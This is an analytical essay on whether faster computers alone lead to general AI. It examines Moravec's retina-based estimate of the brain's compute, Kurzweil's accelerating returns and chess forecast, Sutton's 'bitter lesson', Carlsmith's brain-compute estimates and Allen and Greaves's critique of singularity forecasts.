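# Does more computing power produce more intelligence? Symbolic AI, Watson and the claim that hardware growth is enough

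## What the claim says, and what "more computing" can mean

Some forecasters argue that machine intelligence will rise with the processing power of computers until machines can do whatever the human mind can do. Roboticists, science-fiction writers and heads of AI companies have made such forecasts, and some derive the date more or less directly from the hardware trend. The argument depends on the assumption that intelligence is a single quantity and that computation produces it. Its proponents also tend to treat "more computing" as one thing, although extra computing power can be used for several quite different purposes.

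More computing can mean running the same steps faster, which gives the same answers sooner, or running more steps, which may give different answers. The oldest chess program illustrates both. In 1948, the mathematician Alan Turing and his friend David Champernowne wrote a set of rules for choosing chess moves, before any machine could run them. Turing worked through the rules with pencil and paper, which took him from fifteen minutes to more than half an hour a move. *Reconstructing Turing's "Paper Machine"* (Friedel and Kasparov, 2017) describes a modern engine that applies the same rules, with the same look-ahead of three plies (a ply is one move by one player), in under five milliseconds. The engine is at least 180,000 times faster than Turing was, but its evaluation of a position is no better. It departs from his recorded moves in ten places, probably because of slips and shortcuts in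 the hand calculation. Kasparov, the former world champion, also guessed that the engine could beat most amateurs at five seconds a move. That is about a thousand times what the three-ply look-ahead needs, so the extra time presumably goes into looking further ahead, which will sometimes change the move the engine chooses.

The amount of computing is usually called compute, meaning the number of elementary operations that a computation uses. Researchers often count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication. Compute is a total, so a job of 10^18 FLOP uses the same compute whether it takes a second or a year. The rate is measured in FLOP per second.

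### Four uses of extra compute

The simplest use of more computing is to finish the same work sooner. Brundage (2015), in *Modeling Progress in AI*, borrows the distinction between the speed of a performance and its level from the study of human intelligence. If the software stays the same, faster hardware always improves the speed but may not raise the level. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, used the term "weak superhumanity" for a human-equivalent mind that only runs faster. He asked whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would reach a human insight, even after a thousand years of dog life. He thought the case would be more interesting if someone rewired the dog's mind before speeding it up.

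Faster computing does raise a machine's level of intelligence when a task has a deadline. A robot, for example, has to locate a wall before it reaches it. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalls that in the early 1970s his laboratory's mainframe was far too slow to do even simple stereo vision in real time.

Extra compute can also go into search, which means generating possible moves, proofs or plans and evaluating them to choose one. If each position offers B continuations, a search D steps deep has B^D branches. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, give the simple example of ten moves per ply (one player's turn). Searching four plies takes 10,000 evaluations and searching six takes a million, so a thousandfold increase in compute extends the search by only three plies.

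A third use of more computing is to train a larger model. A model here is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, and training fits those numbers to data. Training compute is what developers use once, to do the fitting; inference compute is what the finished model uses each time it answers. Faster processors let researchers fit networks with more adjustable numbers to more data in a reasonable time, which Brundage counts as a gain in level. Training in effect produces a new program, whereas a deeper search runs the old one for longer.

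Finally, researchers can run more experiments. Brundage treats this as an indirect route. If a research field is searching for better algorithms, hardware speeds up that search in addition to what it does for any one system. A good enough algorithm found this way may also run on the old machine.

These uses compete for the same machines, and in practice they all grew together. The fact that AI improved as computers got faster therefore doesn't show which use caused the improvement.

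### Processor speed, number of processors, memory

A computer can perform more operations per second if it has faster processors or more of them, but adding processors helps less than speeding them up when they have to wait for each other's results. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University and the best-known advocate of hardware-based forecasts, met this problem in 1992, when he tried to fit a robot-mapping program onto a Connection Machine with 4,096 small processors. He tried half a dozen arrangements, but the program had to align two separate grids of data repeatedly, and the delays in moving data limited it to about 40 MIPS (million instructions per second). The workstation on his desk ran at 20 MIPS. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, replying to criticism from the economist Robin Hanson (1998), he concluded that two workstations would have been cheaper and more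 convenient.

Game search suits parallel machines better, since different processors can examine different branches. Thompson and colleagues compare the hardware of Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Kasparov at chess in 1997, with that of AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol about twenty years later. AlphaGo had roughly 75 times as many processors, and chips had become about 100 times better, so it had about 7,500 times the computing power. The chips improved through two decades of engineering, and the number of processors grew because someone was willing to pay for more. Using many processors also depends on software. Brundage points to DistBelief, a 2012 system that made large clusters usable for training neural networks.

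More computing can also mean more memory, which is separate from processing speed. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) estimates the brain's processing power and memory capacity separately. A machine with too little memory cannot hold the program or the facts it needs, however fast its processors are. Stored knowledge can also sometimes replace calculation. Chess masters recognise patterns on the board, around 50,000 by one estimate from the 1970s, and a player who recognises a position has less to work out.

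### Three versions of the claim

The strict version is that running existing programs on faster machines is enough for general intelligence. The method version is that a few general methods, chiefly search and learning, become generally intelligent when they get enough compute. In the inducement version, hardware plays a less direct role. Cheap compute leads researchers to find the missing programs, so hardware growth determines when general intelligence arrives.

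Few named authors hold the strict version. Vinge comes close. He expected greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, and based this forecast largely on the hardware trend. But he also expected creating the software to be "a tricky process" with many false starts, and inferred that hardware would have to exceed the brain's power by a good margin before the machines arrived. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, also treats creating the software as a separate question from the processing power of brains and computers.

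The text usually cited for the method version is *The Bitter Lesson*, an essay by the AI researcher Rich Sutton (2019). Sutton wrote that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective", and he attributed this to the continued fall in the cost of a unit of computation. Most researchers, he argued, work as if the available compute were constant, which makes it attractive to build in human knowledge, but much more compute becomes available over a period somewhat longer than a typical project. Michael Nielsen, in his notes on the essay, names search and learning as the methods Sutton has in mind. Sutton's sentence only compares methods with each other. The method version adds the claim that the most effective methods will reach general intelligence.

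Moravec holds the inducement version of the claim. "I think computer power is the pacing factor for AI," he told Hanson, while granting that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly received enormous machines. In his toy model, 1,000 researchers each have a 100-MIPS computer, full AI needs 100 million MIPS, and the cost of computing halves every year. The hardware needs a millionfold improvement, which is about twenty doublings, so AI arrives in year 20. If half the researchers were dismissed and their salaries spent on machines for the rest, it could arrive in year 19. If only ten remained, each with a supercomputer, the hardware would be ready in year 14.

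Moravec himself doubted the last case, because ten people could not do enough trial and error in the time. This is a large concession, because the model gets its dates by assuming that the programs will be ready when the machines are. Hanson replied that the model lacked the essential part: how many trials the discovery needs, what resources each one takes, and how the rate of successful trials depends on people and on machines. The inducement version can also be disputed. John McCarthy, Moravec's adviser and one of the founders of the field, held that existing computers were already sufficient and that AI lacked theory.

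Different evidence bears on each version. An old program that gains nothing from a new machine counts against the strict version but not the other two. If the program does improve, that supports the strict version only if the improvement extends beyond the task it was built for. The method version would be weakened if search and learning levelled off while compute kept rising. The inducement version would be weakened if ample hardware had been available for decades and nobody had written the needed program. Chess programs, logic solvers, hand-built knowledge bases, IBM's Watson and language models provide test cases for all three.

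### Symbolic AI and two other kinds of program

For much of the field's early history, "existing programs" meant symbolic AI: programs that manipulate explicit symbols by rules, usually with search and with a store of facts that people have written. A very small one might hold this rule:

- If X is a parent of Y, and Y is a parent of Z, then X is a grandparent of Z.

The program starts with two facts, that Ada is a parent of Ben and that Ben is a parent of Cleo. It matches them to the rule's two conditions, puts Ada, Ben and Cleo in the places of X, Y and Z, and adds the new fact that Ada is a grandparent of Cleo. A machine a thousand times faster derives the same fact in a thousandth of the time. But no machine, however fast, can conclude from this store that Ada is older than Ben, because nobody has written a rule about age. Speed starts to matter as the store grows. With a thousand parent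 facts, a program that naively tries every pair has a million pairs to check.

The boldest statement of what such programs could achieve came from Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who had helped write some of the first ones. *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (Newell and Simon, 1975), their Turing Award lecture, printed in 1976, defines a physical symbol system as a machine that holds physical patterns (symbols), combines them into larger structures (expressions), and runs processes that create, modify, copy and destroy those expressions. An expression can stand for an object, so that the system can act on the object or behave in ways that depend on it. It can also stand for a process, which the system can then carry out. Their physical symbol system hypothesis is that such a machine has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action".

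Newell and Simon used "necessary" to mean that any generally intelligent system, including a person, will turn out on analysis to be a physical symbol system. They used "sufficient" to mean that if such a system is large enough, someone can make it generally intelligent by organising it further. The second definition doesn't support the strict version of the claim, because it requires organisation as well as size. Newell and Simon thought search was fundamental to problem solving but denied that the amount of search measures the amount of intelligence, since a system with enough knowledge of the task goes more or less straight to the goal. They also warned against relying on even the biggest and fastest computers to make up for a program's lack of knowledge. They offered all this as an empirical hypothesis and said it could be false.

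A Watson-style system, named after the IBM program that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, answers questions by combining many hand-engineered language, search and reasoning components with learned weights. It collects candidate answers, scores the evidence for each, and gives the one with the best score. Unlike a purely symbolic program, it rarely proves an answer from rules.

A neural network is a model that passes numbers through layers of simple units, and training sets the strengths of the connections between units. Nobody writes its rules or facts. What it has learned is spread across the connection strengths, with no explicit list of symbols that a person could read and correct.

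### Equal gains for each tenfold increase

How much does more compute buy? In several fields the returns are logarithmic, which means that each tenfold increase in compute adds about the same amount to performance. As a formula,

$$P = a + b \log_{10} C,$$

where P is the performance score, C is compute, and b is the gain from each factor of ten. Going from 1 unit of compute to 10 buys as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000, although the second step needs a thousand times as much extra compute.

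Thompson and colleagues found this pattern in records of chess, Go, weather forecasting and protein folding. A tenfold increase in compute was associated with about a third of a degree less error in three-day weather forecasts and 6.7 more points on a 100-point scale for predicted protein shapes. In chess, it was associated with 242 more points of Elo rating, a scale of playing strength. These correlations come from decades in which programmers were also improving their methods, so some of the gains attributed to compute may have come from better methods.

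Search trees suggest one source of the logarithm. If each position allows B moves, searching to depth D takes N = B^D evaluations, so D = log N / log B and depth grows with the logarithm of the work. After one move by each side there are 400 possible positions in chess and about 130,000 in Go, so a tenfold increase in exhaustive search should add about three-quarters of a ply in chess and less than half a ply in Go. But the gain in Go, 246 points, was almost the same as in chess, so search depth cannot be the whole explanation. Real programs do not search exhaustively, and they use some of their compute to judge positions better.

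For decades few people had reason to notice that the returns to compute were logarithmic, because compute grew exponentially. If compute multiplies by the same factor every year, its logarithm rises by the same amount every year, and so does performance. The compute behind chess programs grew by about 38 per cent a year, which raises its base-10 logarithm by 0.14. At 242 Elo points per tenfold increase in compute, that gives 34 points a year, close to the 37.6 points a year that chess programs actually averaged over six decades. A chart of playing strength by year showed steady progress, but it did not show that each further 242 points took ten times as much compute.

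Economists usually assume instead that output follows a power law, meaning that it varies as compute raised to some fixed power. Exponential growth in compute then produces exponential growth in output, even when each extra unit of compute adds less than the last. If output grows with the logarithm of compute, the same hardware trend produces only linear growth. A forecast of runaway intelligence from hardware growth alone therefore requires a stronger relation between compute and output than these records show.

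The AI industry has since come to describe its own progress as logarithmic. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in *Three Observations* in 2025 that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources" used to train and run it, which he said include data as well as training and inference compute. Such a claim depends as much on how intelligence is measured as on the AI systems themselves. Altman's sentence doesn't define intelligence the way Elo points and degrees of forecast error are defined, and a different choice of units could give the same history a differently shaped curve.

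At a growth rate of 38 per cent a year, a tenfold increase takes about seven years. If the price of computing stopped falling, the next equal step would cost ten times as much as the last, and the one after that a hundred times as much.

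## The case that computing power brings intelligence

Forecasting machine intelligence from hardware requires estimates of how much compute a mind uses and when that much compute will be affordable. Moravec gave both in his 1998 paper on when hardware would match the brain. He measured computing power in MIPS (millions of instructions per second) and began his estimate for the brain with the eye.

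### Moravec's estimate from the retina

The retina is a thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Neuroscientists understand it unusually well, and roboticists had written programs that do similar work, so Moravec could compare the two. His calculation has four steps:

1. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina. Each carries the signal for one small patch of the image, indicating an edge or a movement there.
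2. The retina processes about ten such images a second, which makes ten million detections a second.
3. A robot-vision program needs about 100 instructions per detection. Matching the retina therefore takes a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS.
4. The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. If the rest of the brain computes as much per cubic centimetre, matching it takes 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions a second.

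The last step scales from the retina to the brain by volume. In the 1980s Moravec had scaled by the number of neurons and arrived at 10^13. He recalled in 2004 that he changed the method because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. The choice greatly affects the estimate. The 1998 paper gives the retina 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, a ratio of 1,000. Scaling by that ratio gives one million MIPS, and the largest supercomputers of 1998 could already do a few million.

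Moravec used chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. He rated Deep Blue at chess as equal to a general-purpose computer of about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of that estimate. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brainpower to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth. If so, his close match with Deep Blue supported the estimate. But nobody had measured that efficiency, and a tenth or a hundredth would have sounded just as plausible.

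Moravec argued that nobody would use a twenty-million-dollar supercomputer to do one person's work, so human-like machines would make economic sense only when their "brains" cost about $1,000. Computers had doubled in capacity every two years after the war, every eighteen months in the 1980s and about every twelve months in the late 1990s. AI programs in 1998 ran on about 500 MIPS, nearly eighteen doublings short of the target. At one doubling every eighteen months, the gap would close in the mid-2020s. Moravec himself forecast that the hardware would be available in cheap machines in the 2020s and in home computers before 2030.

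The hardware half of this forecast has held up well. In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, written for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2020) notes that a V100 graphics processor cost about $10,000 and performed up to 10^14 floating-point operations per second. That is the speed Moravec forecast, at ten times his price and a decade before his latest date, although a floating-point operation and a computer instruction are not quite the same unit.

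His earlier dates were less accurate. In 1974 he put the requirement at 10^12 operations a second and thought that an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could reach it in about ten years, for a few billion dollars. *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, from the late 1970s, offered a route to human equivalence "perhaps by the next decade". When no such programme appeared, he assumed a single supercomputer instead, then a $10,000 machine, and finally a $1,000 one. His estimate of the requirement rose a hundredfold over those years, but the date moved mainly because the sum he expected anyone to spend fell more than a millionfold.

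### Why Moravec expected programs to follow

The retina calculation estimates how much computing power is needed but doesn't supply the program. Moravec, who holds the inducement version of the claim, argued from history that the programs would be written. In computer vision, each tenfold increase in power had made a new kind of task possible. At 1 MIPS a program could track a white line, at 10 MIPS follow a complex grey patch, and at 100 MIPS follow a road. He expected 1,000 MIPS to be enough for a coarse sense of three-dimensional space, and 10,000 MIPS for finding objects in clutter.

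Programming methods also changed. At 1 MIPS, code refined by hand gave the best results. At 100 MIPS, a program could weigh its data against so many hypotheses, with so many adjustable settings, that a learning procedure chose the settings better than a programmer did. For example, programs for reading printed text relied on hand-built detectors for parts of letters at 10 MIPS, but past 100 MIPS researchers could train them on examples of unusual typefaces. More power lets researchers hand over part of the programming to the machine, which gives the inducement version a mechanism.

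Critics could object that AI made little progress during decades of rapid hardware growth. Moravec replied that AI researchers had not been using the extra power. Between 1960 and 1990 general computer power rose 100,000-fold, but AI programs ran at about 1 MIPS throughout. As funding tightened and the number of research groups grew, the groups bought cheaper machines instead of faster ones. After 1990 the power available to each program doubled yearly, and machines began to recognise speech and drive across country. In 1996 a theorem-proving program, EQP, settled a conjecture in algebra that had eluded mathematicians for sixty years. The run took five weeks at 50 MIPS and would have taken nearly five years at 1 MIPS.

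This is a good answer to the charge that thirty years of faster computers had achieved nothing. It is weaker as evidence that hardware determines the rate of progress, because other resources also arrived in the 1990s. Sphinx II, a speech recogniser that Moravec cites, learned from hundreds of hours of recordings by thousands of volunteers, which faster processors could not supply. His record of vision tasks also stops at 10,000 MIPS because there were no larger experiments, so the remaining factor of 10,000 is extrapolation.

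Moravec pictured human abilities as a landscape, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and locomotion and social interaction on the peaks. In his picture, growing computer power floods the landscape from the bottom up. The comparison holds only if every ability has a height on the same scale, so that enough computing power must eventually reach it.

### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

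In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001) places the growth of computing in a much longer history, treating technology as a continuation of biological evolution. He claims that two feedback loops speed up both. In the first, each stage produces more capable methods, which are used to create the next stage, so progress grows exponentially. In the second, a process attracts more resources as it becomes more cost-effective, so the rate of growth itself rises. Kurzweil calls the combination "double" exponential growth.

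In Kurzweil's account, any technology eventually runs out of room to improve, and another then takes over. He expected transistors on chips to stop shrinking by 2019 but did not expect computing to slow down, because integrated circuits were already the fifth technology in the series, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. As evidence, he plotted 49 machines by speed per $1,000, which doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by the time he wrote.

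Kurzweil uses such trends to predict a "Singularity", a period of change so rapid that it breaks with all earlier history. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical account, gives his dates as 2029 for an AI that can do everything a human can and 2045 for the Singularity.

The second level of growth matters because, with logarithmic returns, exponential growth in compute gives only linear progress. But suppose that compute grows double-exponentially:

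$$C = e^{e^{kt}}, \quad \text{so} \quad \ln C = e^{kt}.$$

If performance rises with the logarithm of compute, and that logarithm grows exponentially, then performance grows exponentially too. Kurzweil could therefore accept logarithmic returns and still forecast runaway progress, as long as the time compute takes to double keeps shrinking.

Computing power per dollar does not seem to have kept doubling every year. Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that the industry was adding one MIPS per $1,000 every day, which, with yearly doubling, implies roughly 400 or 500 MIPS per $1,000. Carlsmith's figures for the V100 chip come to 10^13 operations a second per $1,000 in 2020. That is between fourteen and fifteen doublings in nearly twenty years, or one about every sixteen months. The comparison is crude because it sets instructions on an ordinary computer against arithmetic on a specialised chip, but that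 difference probably overstates the increase.

In *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence*, Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs 2 × 10^16 calculations a second, based on about a hundred trillion connections between neurons at about 200 calculations a second each. This is 200 times Moravec's figure, but a factor of 200 is less than eight doublings, so at one doubling a year their forecasts differ by less than eight years. With exponential growth, even a large error in the brain estimate has little effect on a hardware forecast. If growth slows, the same error shifts the forecast by more years.

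Kurzweil treated the software as a separate problem. In Edge's *The Singularity*, he said many observers accepted that the hardware would arrive within about twenty years, but that whether the software would exist was "more controversial". He expected researchers to devise it largely by learning how the brain works, a view close to the inducement version.

### The chess forecast

Kurzweil's best-known successful prediction was about chess. In *The Age of Intelligent Machines*, written in the 1980s, he calculated how many moves ahead a program would have to look to play like a world champion, and when special-purpose chess computers would be fast enough to do it. He arrived at 1998, and Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997.

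In *A Formula for Intelligence*, Kurzweil (1992) describes a chess program that chooses its best move on the assumption that its opponent will do the same, and applies this rule again to each reply. The program would play perfectly if it followed every line to the end of the game, but Kurzweil calculates that its first move would then take about 40 billion years. It therefore stops at some depth and judges the position by a simple method, such as adding up the value of the pieces. Each further move of look-ahead multiplies the computation by about eight, so exponential growth in computing power raises the program's rating at a steady rate.

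By Kurzweil's count, chess programs' ratings were rising by 45 points a year. The best programs were rated about 2600 and the world champion 2800. At that rate, counting from September 1992, the programs would close the 200-point gap in about four and a half years, by early 1997. Kurzweil wrote only that it was "a matter of a few years", but his numbers gave a very good estimate.

The success shows that forecasters can use hardware growth to predict when an achievement will happen if they have a method that improves with compute, a scale that measures the improvement, and a known score to beat. Chess had all three. General intelligence has no agreed scale and no known target score, so forecasters have no comparable curve to extend. Money also affected when the chess achievement happened. Moravec observed that the prestige of chess had attracted computer companies for decades, while the rest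 of AI made do with slow machines.

One correct date is also a small sample. In the 1970s, Moravec reasoned from hardware that machines would reach human equivalence within a decade, and he was wrong. Judging the method would require all the forecasts people made with it, including the forgotten ones.

Kurzweil thought some problems needed more than search. In the 1992 column he put chess in a middle category of problems, where search with a simple evaluation is enough. He wrote that Go needs a deeper judgement of the position, and for this he looked to neural networks that learn from examples. So by 1992 he had named both search and learning, the two methods that Sutton later built a general argument on.

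### Sutton's "bitter lesson"

Sutton drew his evidence from four fields. In chess, programs built on human understanding of the game lost to programs that searched deeply on special hardware. The same thing happened in Go twenty years later, where the winning programs also learned to evaluate positions by playing against themselves. In a 1970s speech recognition competition, systems that relied on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract lost to statistical models that did far more computation. In computer vision, researchers replaced hand-designed descriptions of edges and shapes with networks that learn which features to detect.

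He saw the same sequence each time. Researchers build their knowledge into a system, which helps at first and satisfies them. Progress then levels off, and the built-in knowledge can even get in the way. The breakthrough comes from people who scale up search and learning. He also considers the contents of minds endlessly complex, so he thought programmers should stop trying to write them down and build in only the methods that can find them. He wanted agents that can "discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered".

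This argument supports the method version but not the strict one. In each of Sutton's examples, somebody wrote a new program. In Go, other programs replaced the ones that relied on human knowledge, which had not become champions when researchers moved them to faster machines. Sutton also says that compute helped once researchers had found a way to use it well, which allows a role for invention. His strongest statement about the future, that search and learning "seem to scale arbitrarily", falls short of predicting general intelligence.

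The examples behind the lesson also relied partly on human knowledge. Moravec reports that Deep Blue's builders credited its raw speed above all, but also listed a large database of openings and endgames, and scoring functions that they had tuned with grandmasters. Sutton acknowledges that modern vision networks still use convolution, which applies the same small detector everywhere in an image. A designer who uses it builds in the knowledge that an object looks much the same wherever it appears. The evidence supports a preference for methods that improve with compute, but it doesn't show that such methods work best without human knowledge.

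Language models are a similarly awkward case because they use enormous amounts of compute but also learn from text in which people have written down what they already know. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton himself doubted that language models were a clear case of the bitter lesson, and said he expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them.

### Later estimates of the brain's compute

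Carlsmith consulted more than thirty experts and tried several methods. The one he trusts most starts from signals between neurons, which send brief electrical pulses, called spikes, across connections called synapses. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and Carlsmith thinks a neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times a second on average, so 10^13 to 10^15 spikes reach synapses every second. If computing the effect of each one takes 1 to 100 FLOP, the total is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second. He thinks that learning plausibly fits within the same range and that the brain's other signalling processes add little, though he calls these questions very open.

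He also examined Moravec's method. Besides detecting edges and motion, the retina can anticipate movement, signal the absence of something it had predicted, and adapt to changes in lighting. Judging from neural networks that predict the retina's output more fully, the retina alone may need 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP per second, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure. Scaling up from the retina to the brain adds more uncertainty, because the scaling factor ranges from 1,000 to a million depending on whether it is based on volume, mass, synapses, neurons or energy use.

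| Estimate | Starting point | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1974 | Switching operations in the brain | 10^12 |
| Moravec, mid-1980s | Retina, scaled by neurons | 10^13 |
| Moravec, 1998 | Retina, scaled by volume | 10^14 |
| Kurzweil | Connections × 200 a second | 2 × 10^16 |
| Carlsmith | Spikes arriving at synapses | 10^13 to 10^17 |
| Carlsmith | Network models of the retina, scaled up | 10^16 to 10^20 |

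The highest figure is 100 million times the lowest, a gap of nearly 27 doublings. If computing power doubles every eighteen months, hardware would reach the highest figure about forty years after the lowest. Carlsmith gives the highest figures little weight because the network models may use far more computation than the task requires. He thinks 10^15 FLOP per second is more likely than not enough to match the brain's performance, and gives less than a 10 per cent chance that more than 10^21 is needed. Both judgements depend on having the right software, which he says may be very hard to create.

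### From an operation count to a date

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, rejected this style of forecasting in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He argued that an artificial mind would not use computation in the way a brain does, so we can't infer how much the machine will need from how much a brain uses. He pointed out that the brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that general AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts.

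One reply is that an estimate of the brain's computing power sets an upper bound on the hardware needed. Carlsmith compares it to planning a brick bridge by studying an old bridge across the same river. If the old bridge contains 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 are enough, and the minimum may be much lower. Likewise, if a brain does its work with the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP per second, then some program can do that work on a machine of that speed. This answers the claim that the task must always need vastly more hardware.

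The reply defends Moravec's estimate but not his date. The bound applies to the best program that could exist, and the first program researchers find may need far more computing power than a brain. It may also need less, in which case the hardware was sufficient years earlier and something else caused the delay. To forecast a date from the bound, Moravec had to add the claim that programs appear soon after affordable hardware does, and he supported this with the history of robotics, not with the retina.

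The count also covers only running a finished system. By 2020 Fugaku, a supercomputer that cost about a billion dollars, could perform about 4 × 10^17 FLOP per second, more than the top of Carlsmith's main range, but nobody had a program that would make it do everything a person can. A single machine at that price doesn't refute the inducement version, which depends on cheap compute for many researchers. But Carlsmith points out that if researchers get the program by training, they have to run the system many times before it is any good. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero played about five million games against itself in training.

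## The case that faster machines still need better programs

Moravec and Kurzweil both assumed that the right programs would appear soon after the hardware did. In October 2011 Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves attacked that assumption in *Technology Review*. Their article, "The Singularity Isn't Near", contradicted the title of Kurzweil's 2005 book and disputed his predicted date of 2045 for the singularity. Kurzweil replied in the same magazine a week later. A blog post, *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011), reprints long extracts from both articles.

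### Allen and Greaves's argument

Allen and Greaves distrusted any extrapolation of a technological trend, but their main objection would stand even if computers kept getting faster. "It isn't enough to just run today's software faster," they wrote, because human-level AI would need more capable programs. AI Impacts (2015), in *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, reconstructs the argument roughly as follows:

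1. Human-level AI needs better software as well as better hardware.
2. To get that software, people must understand the brain scientifically, copy a brain, or build something equivalent from scratch.
3. Brain science has barely begun to explain cognition, and it is not accelerating enough to finish the job by 2045.
4. A copy made from brain scans would work only if scientists also knew how the scanned parts behave, and they know little about that.
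5. AI research is far from building an equivalent from scratch, and its progress is not exponential either.
6. Human-level AI will therefore not arrive by 2045.

Allen and Greaves expected slow progress because of what they called the complexity brake. As scientists study a natural system more deeply, they need more and more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories to describe it. Allen and Greaves added that discovery is irregular. In a passage that *Existential risk from AI* quotes, they say that major conceptual breakthroughs don't arrive when predicted, and that a new paradigm sometimes forces scientists to reconsider what they thought was settled.

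A brake of this kind does not have to stop progress. Suppose that each new level of understanding takes twice as much research as the one before, and that better instruments and computers double the amount of research every ten years. Exponential growth in research then produces steady progress of one level per decade, which is too slow for Kurzweil's forecast but may still reach the goal eventually. Whether it does so by 2045 depends on how many levels remain and how quickly the difficulty rises. Allen and Greaves gave no figures for either. AI Impacts similarly objects that without comparable measures of progress in brain science and AI, nobody can tell whether slow progress will miss a particular date.

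Allen and Greaves, quoted in Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity*, compared copying a brain to simulating a bird's flight. A complete diagram of the bird's anatomy would not be enough, they argued, because a programmer would also need to know how everything functions together. Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, replied that scanning lets people simulate systems they do not understand. The two sides seem to mean different things by understanding. A brain simulation needs an accurate account of how each kind of neuron responds to its inputs, but it may not need a theory of how billions of neurons produce reasoning. Similarly, a weather program can compute a storm from the physics of small parcels of air without a theory of that particular storm. An accurate account of every kind of neuron would still be hard to obtain, so Allen and Greaves could be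 right that copying a brain will be slow.

The most doubtful part of Allen and Greaves's case is the claim that advanced software requires "a prior scientific understanding of the foundations of human cognition". The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, had already discussed what looks like a counterexample. Evolution produced human intelligence without intelligence or forethought, so a process can create a mind without understanding one. Evolution had hundreds of millions of years, and the example doesn't show that engineers can do the same with limited time and resources. But it does mean that Allen and Greaves needed a reason to think that no blind process could work with fewer resources, and machine learning was an obvious candidate for such a process.

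### Kurzweil's reply

Kurzweil agreed that his law of accelerating returns is not a law of physics. He compared it to thermodynamics, where the path of a single molecule is unpredictable but the behaviour of the whole gas is very predictable. Likewise, he argued, nobody can predict an individual technology project, but the price and capacity of computing follow regular trends. The comparison is reasonable for the price of computing, which depends on the work of many engineers. It is less convincing for the discovery of a missing idea about cognition, which may depend on a few people.

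Kurzweil argued that software had improved too. *Kurzweil Responds* (Kurzweil, 2011) lists the complaint that software is "stuck in the mud" among the criticisms that his 2005 book set out to answer. His evidence included measured gains in optimisation programs, which find the best plan or schedule under a set of constraints. Those gains refute the idea that software stands still, but they do not show that it was moving towards general intelligence, since a scheduling program can become thousands of times faster without becoming able to do anything else.

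Kurzweil also argued that the brain's design must be much simpler than it looks. He took Allen to be claiming that every structure and circuit in the brain is unique, and replied that the genome is too small to specify such a design. A rough calculation illustrates this. Identifying one neuron among 100 billion takes about 37 bits, or a little under five bytes, so listing where each of the brain's 100 trillion connections leads would take nearly 500 trillion bytes. The human genome holds about 800 million bytes, and in Edge's *One Half an Argument* Kurzweil puts the useful part, after removing repetitions, at 23 million. The genome must therefore contain something shorter than the list. Kurzweil thought it specifies processes that start from random connections and then organise themselves, and patterns that repeat about a billion times across the cortex.

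In *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain* (Freethought Blogs, 2010), the biologist PZ Myers objected to an earlier statement of this argument. He wrote that neurons of one type share a common form, but each also differs from the others in ways that matter and that the genome does not specify. Kurzweil could accept this, because he thought growth and experience supply what the genome leaves out. But an engineer would then have to reproduce the growth and experience as well as the 23 million bytes.

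A short program can also be very hard to find. A 100-byte program is one of about 10^241 possible sequences of that length. The genome's size limits how much design information engineers need, but it is little help in estimating how long they will take to discover it.

Kurzweil's brief point about learning was stronger. Experience adds a great deal of information to a brain beyond what the genome provides, and he said that the same is true of AI systems. A programmer who writes a learning procedure doesn't have to write down, or even know, everything that the finished system will contain. Kurzweil still proposed to work out how the brain's modules process information and to use those methods in AI, and he denied wanting to simulate a whole brain without understanding it. But he also observed that much of AI had progressed without significant insight into how the brain does similar things.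 If so, building AI may not require a prior theory of cognition, and his own programme of brain research would be helpful rather than essential.

Kurzweil did not defend the strict version of the claim in any of these replies, because he assumed that programs would have to change. His point about learning supports the method version. The improvement of software and the compactness of the brain's design support the inducement version, since they suggest that researchers can find the missing programs, but they do not show that hardware determines when this will happen. If much of the improvement in software came from mathematicians' new ideas, then progress does not depend on hardware alone, and a forecaster cannot predict the date from the price of chips.

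### The accelerated dog

Vinge's question about a dog's mind running at very high speed distinguishes faster thinking from better thinking without relying on neuroscience. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the AI researcher Toby Walsh adapts the example, saying that a faster-thinking dog is still unlikely to play chess. He also quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker, who said in 2008, "Sheer processing power is not a pixie dust that magically solves all your problems." Pinker was complaining more broadly that people treat a future they can picture as likely, as with the domed cities and jet-pack commuting forecast when he was growing up.

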